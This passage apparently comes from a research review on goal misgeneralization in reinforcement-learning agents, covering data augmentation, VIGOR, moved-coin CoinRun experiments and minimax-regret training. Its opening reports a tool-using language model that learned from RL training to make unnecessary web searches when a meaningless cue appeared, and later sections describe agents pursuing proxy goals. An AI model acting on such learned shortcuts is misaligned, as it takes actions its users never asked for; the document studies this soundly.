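*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment outside vision, with a language model that uses tools. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They added a meaningless cue, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index, to every question of one type, then tested the model on the other type with and without the cue.

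The model searched the web on 40.1% of simple mathematics problems with the web-index label and 0.9% without it. Labels that suggested programming, which had accompanied the mathematics problems in training, caused no comparable rise in the use of code on factual questions.

Yang and colleagues link this difference to how well the model had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. When they attached the programming labels to the factual questions instead, the labels increased the search rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. A cue therefore had a strong effect only when the model had learned to use the tool well and the cue's wording suggested that tool. The second condition has no obvious counterpart in an agent that starts with random weights, because such an agent has no prior associations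 with colors or shapes.

The web-index label triggered an unnecessary action, but accuracy on the simple problems fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the model could ignore what it found and still solve the problem. A benchmark that recorded only correct answers would have missed nearly all of the change in behavior.

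## Training changes that reduce these failures, and what they leave untouched

Changes to training are possible remedies, and their effects are also evidence about why an agent fails. More varied pictures should help if the agent trained on too few kinds of picture. They shouldn't help if nothing in training separated the intended goal from a proxy, but levels where the two differ should.

### Scrambling the colors

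The usual way to vary the images is data augmentation, which means training the network on altered copies of the images the agent collects. Common alterations include random cropping, random overlay (blending in an unrelated photograph) and color jitter (changing brightness, contrast and saturation). Training this way relies on the assumption that the alteration doesn't change the right action.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, altered the images more drastically by passing them through a small convolutional layer with random weights. If its filter covered a single pixel, the layer would turn that pixel's color values $x_c$ into new values

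$$\hat{x}_k = \sum_c \phi_{kc}\, x_c$$

where the $\phi_{kc}$ are the random weights. Suppose the weights for the first output channel are 0.6 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.2 for blue. A pure yellow pixel, with red and green at 1 and blue at 0, becomes −0.3, while a pure red pixel becomes 0.6. The program draws new weights at every training iteration, so yellow has no lasting code, but a yellow object on a red floor usually still stands out. The actual filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and so disturbs textures too.

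The layer leaves the images unchanged in about a tenth of the iterations, because training only on scrambled images can make learning harder. Lee and colleagues also add a penalty to the training objective, which they call feature matching, for differences between the network's features for the clean and scrambled versions of an image. At test time, the agent scrambles each image in ten ways and averages the resulting action probabilities.

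To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained agents on one CoinRun level for 100 million steps, then changed only the background style. The table gives averages over three runs. Every method listed reached at least 95% success on the original background.

| Training method | Success on new backgrounds |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 34.6% |
| Grayscale images | 26.9% |
| Inverted colors | 37.5% |
| Cutout (covering parts of the image) | 41.9% |
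| Color jitter | 43.1% |
| Random layer | 76.7% |
| Random layer with feature matching | 78.1% |

The level and reward were the same for every method, but scrambling the training images more than doubled success. Much of the loss under new backgrounds must therefore have come from training on too narrow a range of images. In a wider CoinRun test that also changed floors and objects, success was 58.7% with the random layer and 39.8% with cutout.

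Lee and colleagues also tested whether the random layer could stop a network from relying on a misleading cue. They trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The ordinary classifier was right 40.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With the random layer, its accuracy rose to 84.4%. This is good evidence that the random layer can remove a brightness cue, but a classifier doesn't pursue goals, so the result isn't evidence that the layer would correct an agent's wrong goal.

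### Making two pictures of the same state agree

VIGOR (Park et al., 2026) modifies TD-MPC2 to protect it against visual distractions. TD-MPC2 turns an image into a list of features, predicts how they will change under possible actions, and plans several steps ahead. An unfamiliar background distorts the initial features, and because each prediction starts from the previous one, the error can grow with every step of the plan.

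VIGOR uses a light alteration, which shifts the image slightly, and a heavy one, which also overlays another picture. Half of each training batch gets the light version and half gets the heavy version. Two losses then push the network to treat both versions alike:

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \lVert d(z_t, a_t) - z^{\text{light}}_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{enc}} = \left\lVert \frac{z^{\text{heavy}}_t}{\lVert z^{\text{heavy}}_t \rVert} - \frac{z^{\text{light}}_t}{\lVert z^{\text{light}}_t \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

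Here $z$ is the feature list for an image, $a_t$ is the action and $d$ is the learned model that predicts the next features. The first loss penalizes wrong predictions even when the starting image has an overlay. Training applies it at each step of a short imagined sequence, so it also penalizes early distortions that spread to later steps. The second loss directly compares the features of the overlaid and lightly altered versions of the same frame. Both losses use the features of the lightly altered image as a fixed target.

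Park and colleagues tested with seven types of distraction, while most earlier work had used only background colors and background videos. On the control tasks, VIGOR had a mean return of 777.6, compared with 599.1 for TD-MPC2. On four tasks from Robosuite, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door and lifting an object, VIGOR's mean was 131.8 and TD-MPC2's was 40.2.

The Robosuite scores vary widely, which the means don't show. The average over the middle half of the scores was 58.7 for VIGOR and 1.7 for TD-MPC2, so the unprotected agent scored almost nothing in a typical test.

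Heavy alteration alone doesn't explain the gain. When Park and colleagues heavily altered the whole batch, the agent reached only 48% of VIGOR's performance on the control tasks. If that percentage refers to the same average, the agent's return was about 370, well below that of TD-MPC2 with no protection. When they replaced the overlay with other kinds of alteration but kept the two losses, the agent remained robust.

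Neither loss uses the reward. Both require only that the network respond in the same way to two pictures of the same state, and adding them recovered much of the lost return. This supports the view that the control agents had lost competence, since the new losses contain no information about a different goal.

### When the alteration removes something the agent needs

Cherepanov and colleagues tried several such methods on eight of the hardest pairs in KAGE-Bench. One was a form of cutout that covers parts of the image with random colors. The table compares test returns for agents trained with this cutout and agents trained with plain PPO.

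| Change at test | Plain PPO | With color cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Black background to noise | −1,979 | −304 |
| Black background to purple | −1,489 | −261 |
| Seven copies of the agent | −618 | −191 |
| Four lights | −757 | −535 |
| Higher brightness | −632 | −323 |
| Hue shifted by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Bright light at the center | −1,071 | −577 |
| Cyan platforms to red | −280 | −605 |

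Cutout helped on seven of the eight pairs, but the agents still often failed to finish. Their success rate was 0.34 with seven copies of the agent in view and 0.03 after the hue changed.

The cutout agents also learned the original game more reliably, with a training success of 1.00 on all eight pairs, compared with 0.60 to 0.95 for plain PPO. The cutout agents ran on different code from the plain PPO agents, so some of the improvement may not be due to cutout.

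Cutout lowered success from 0.32 to 0.04 when the platforms were red. The agents may have learned to ignore patches of unfamiliar color, which would help when the patch is a new background but hurt when it is the ground. This would explain both the largest gains and the one loss, but no experiment has tested it.

None of the other methods learned the game. Training success was about 0.01 for PPO with random cropping and resizing, and for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which reuse earlier experience. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that the agents need to know exactly where things are on the screen to time their jumps, and that moving or cropping the image destroys this information. The crop sometimes removed the agent from view.

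The comparison between the two versions of PPO supports them, because cropping failed where cutout worked. The case is weaker for the other three methods, which also use a different kind of learning algorithm. A simple shift moves the agent and the next ledge together, so the distance between them stays the same.

In the Distracting Control Suite experiments, random cropping roughly tripled the agents' returns on clean images. Altering images helps only if it changes something the task doesn't depend on, which varies from task to task.

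### Moving the coin

Visual variety did not fix a different failure in the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Even after training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, their agents ran past the coin when it was moved.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agents ignored it, and moving it more often helped further. The graphics and the reward rule stayed the same. The agents had evidently been able to learn to seek the coin, but the original training had not required it.

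To test whether the original agents had learned to head for the end wall, which is a visible object, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable. The agents ran through it every time they reached it (n = 114). The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and seeing the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The agents' actions therefore followed a direction, which is a fact about the state, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to a place.

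Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because the coin is often on the way to the right-hand end. A simple program that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it could avoid monsters and pits. In one recording, it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind it.

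Ko and Ok's agents got the coin almost as often, in about 54% of episodes, when only the background was new, but their failures were probably due to lost competence.

The 55.50% figure shows roughly how weak the corrective signal was in the 2% experiment. An agent that always runs right misses the coin in about 45% of the levels where the coin has moved. If those levels make up 2% of training, the agent loses only about 0.9% of the available reward ($0.02 \times 0.445 \approx 0.009$). This small loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned to pursue.

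Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to promote their company's method, ACE. It collects unlabeled images from 50 of the new levels and proposes two reward functions, "reach the right" and "get the coin". A person picks the correct one, which is the only human input required, and the agent trains on it in the new levels. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The result is hard to check because ACE is proprietary, and the method isn't zero-shot because the agent trains in the test environment.

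In the maze version, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. More variety in the cheese's position was therefore not enough by itself. An agent that heads for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is a few squares away, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs right can miss a coin in the middle of the level and get no reward.

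### Searching for levels that expose the proxy

A designer who doesn't know the proxy can't easily choose which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a second program, called the adversary, to search for levels where the agent has high regret under the true goal, meaning its return is far below the best possible. Training aims to minimize expected regret on the worst mixture of levels the adversary can choose, an objective known as minimax expected regret.

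In theory, minimax regret training rules out the wrong goals that ordinary training permits. If the agent can tell which level it is in, some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero can therefore lose at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the available levels, however often the proxy and the true goal conflict. In the earlier numerical example, ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.01 permitted a policy that lost more than 0.5 after a shift toward levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Minimax regret training with the same tolerance would limit the loss to 0.01.

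Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner of the maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so going to the dish was a proxy for going to the cheese. In the third, the agent collected keys but earned reward only by opening chests. Chests were plentiful in ordinary training levels and scarce in the other levels, where an agent that had learned to hoard keys would waste time.

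The share of training levels that separated the proxy from the true goal ranged from 0.001% to 10% across experiments. With ordinary training, the agents needed about 10% in the corner and key tasks but only about 1% in the dish task, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner task, 1% was enough for every version of the regret-based methods, and some needed less.

The best results came from ACCEL, a method that also makes small random edits to levels. When given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. Designers usually don't know that number, so the practical version estimates it from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Where chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so its estimated regret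 stays low and the adversary passes over the levels that matter most.

Even with better estimates, the approach would still need an adversary that can find or build levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels. When training doesn't supply such levels, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them, but the edits in the main experiments couldn't.

These agents saw grids that marked the position of each kind of object, with no colors or backgrounds. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about proxies in the state, but they don't directly test appearance shifts. An adversary could in principle choose colors too, and we can infer from the theory that it would then have reason to paint the wrong object in the target's usual color.

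### Why new backgrounds don't correct a wrong destination

Langosco and colleagues don't state their background settings, but they describe no change to Procgen's default, so their agents almost certainly saw many backgrounds in the 100,000 training levels. The agents still learned the proxy of running right, so that much visual variety was not enough to prevent it. The researchers similarly conclude that Procgen's diversity in general is insufficient without another kind of variety. They didn't train a comparison group on plain backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the visual variety weakened the proxy a little, strengthened it or had no effect.

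There is a simple reason to expect no cure. Suppose an augmentation method works perfectly, so that the agent acts the same way in each latent state however the renderer draws it:

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\xi'}(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The policy's return is then the same under both renderers, by the theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues. But a policy that always runs right satisfies this equation just as well as one that seeks the coin, because the equation only compares two pictures of the same state. Telling the two goals apart requires comparing different states, such as levels with the coin in different places.

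The CoinRun test by Lee and colleagues couldn't have distinguished an agent that looked for the coin from one that ignored it and went right. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so both would have scored equally well. Scrambling the colors might even encourage an agent to learn to go right instead of looking for the coin, because it makes the coin harder to recognize but doesn't change the direction the agent has to go.

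Moving the coin during training could make the agent more sensitive to appearance. An agent that seeks the coin has to recognize it, perhaps by its color, whereas painting the coin gray shouldn't affect an agent that simply runs right. The table shows what four kinds of CoinRun training should produce. In the last test, the coin stays at the right-hand end but turns gray, and a harmless block in the opposite direction turns gold.

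| Training | New backgrounds | Coin moved | Gray coin, gold block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right, ordinary colors | Often fails (tested) | Runs past it (tested) | Reaches the coin (predicted) |
| Coin at the right, scrambled colors | Fails less often (tested) | Runs past it (predicted) | Reaches the coin (predicted) |
| Coin sometimes moved, ordinary colors | Often fails (predicted) | Seeks it far more often (tested) | May go to the block (predicted) |
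| Coin sometimes moved, scrambled colors | Fails less often (predicted) | Seeks it far more often (predicted) | Reaches the coin by its shape (predicted) |

The tested results come from separate experiments with different numbers of levels, so one study that trained all four groups would be more convincing. The second row matters most for safety. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and others that making a system's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse. An agent that copes with any background but runs past the coin would be a small example, because it would head for the wrong destination where a less robust agent would have got stuck.

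### Goals that depend on color

Scrambling should work better against a proxy that depends on color. Suppose an agent trains to reach a yellow line, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, but the random layer changes the line's color at almost every iteration. Neither yellow nor any single color channel would reliably mark the target, so the agent would have to use the line's shape. It should then choose a red line over a yellow gem. This is an inference, and the closest test of it is the experiment with dogs and cats.

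The same treatment would harm an agent whose goal depends on color. Suppose a maze holds two gems of the same shape, a yellow one worth 1 and a red one worth nothing. Touching either ends the episode. If every image has scrambled colors, the agent can't tell the gems apart and earns 0.5 on average. It might do better if the walls or floor always had the same original color, because it could compare the gems with them to work out how the layer had changed the colors. An agent can't use information that is missing from the image, but how much a real agent would lose depends on the details.

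In the version by Lee and colleagues, about a tenth of the training images keep their colors. An agent that learned to use color in those images and guessed in the rest would earn $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ in training and could still score 1 on clean images at test. Feature matching discourages this by penalizing the network for responding differently to clean and scrambled images.

Minimax regret doesn't avoid the problem if the adversary can also scramble the colors. The guarantee requires the agent to tell levels apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when the agent can't, the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid. In the two-gem maze, that regret is 0.5.

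A designer who wants the agent to collect lines of any color can also separate color from shape in a few training levels and reward the agent for reaching the line. A designer who wants yellow objects instead can reward it for reaching the gem in those levels. Both choices leave the colors in the image, as does Dunion and colleagues' method of separating features by conditional mutual information. The dish experiment supports this approach, since separating the cheese from the dish in about 1% of levels was enough for ordinary training. No one has tested whether so few levels would also be enough for color and shape in images, and the method works only if the designer can say which object should earn the reward.
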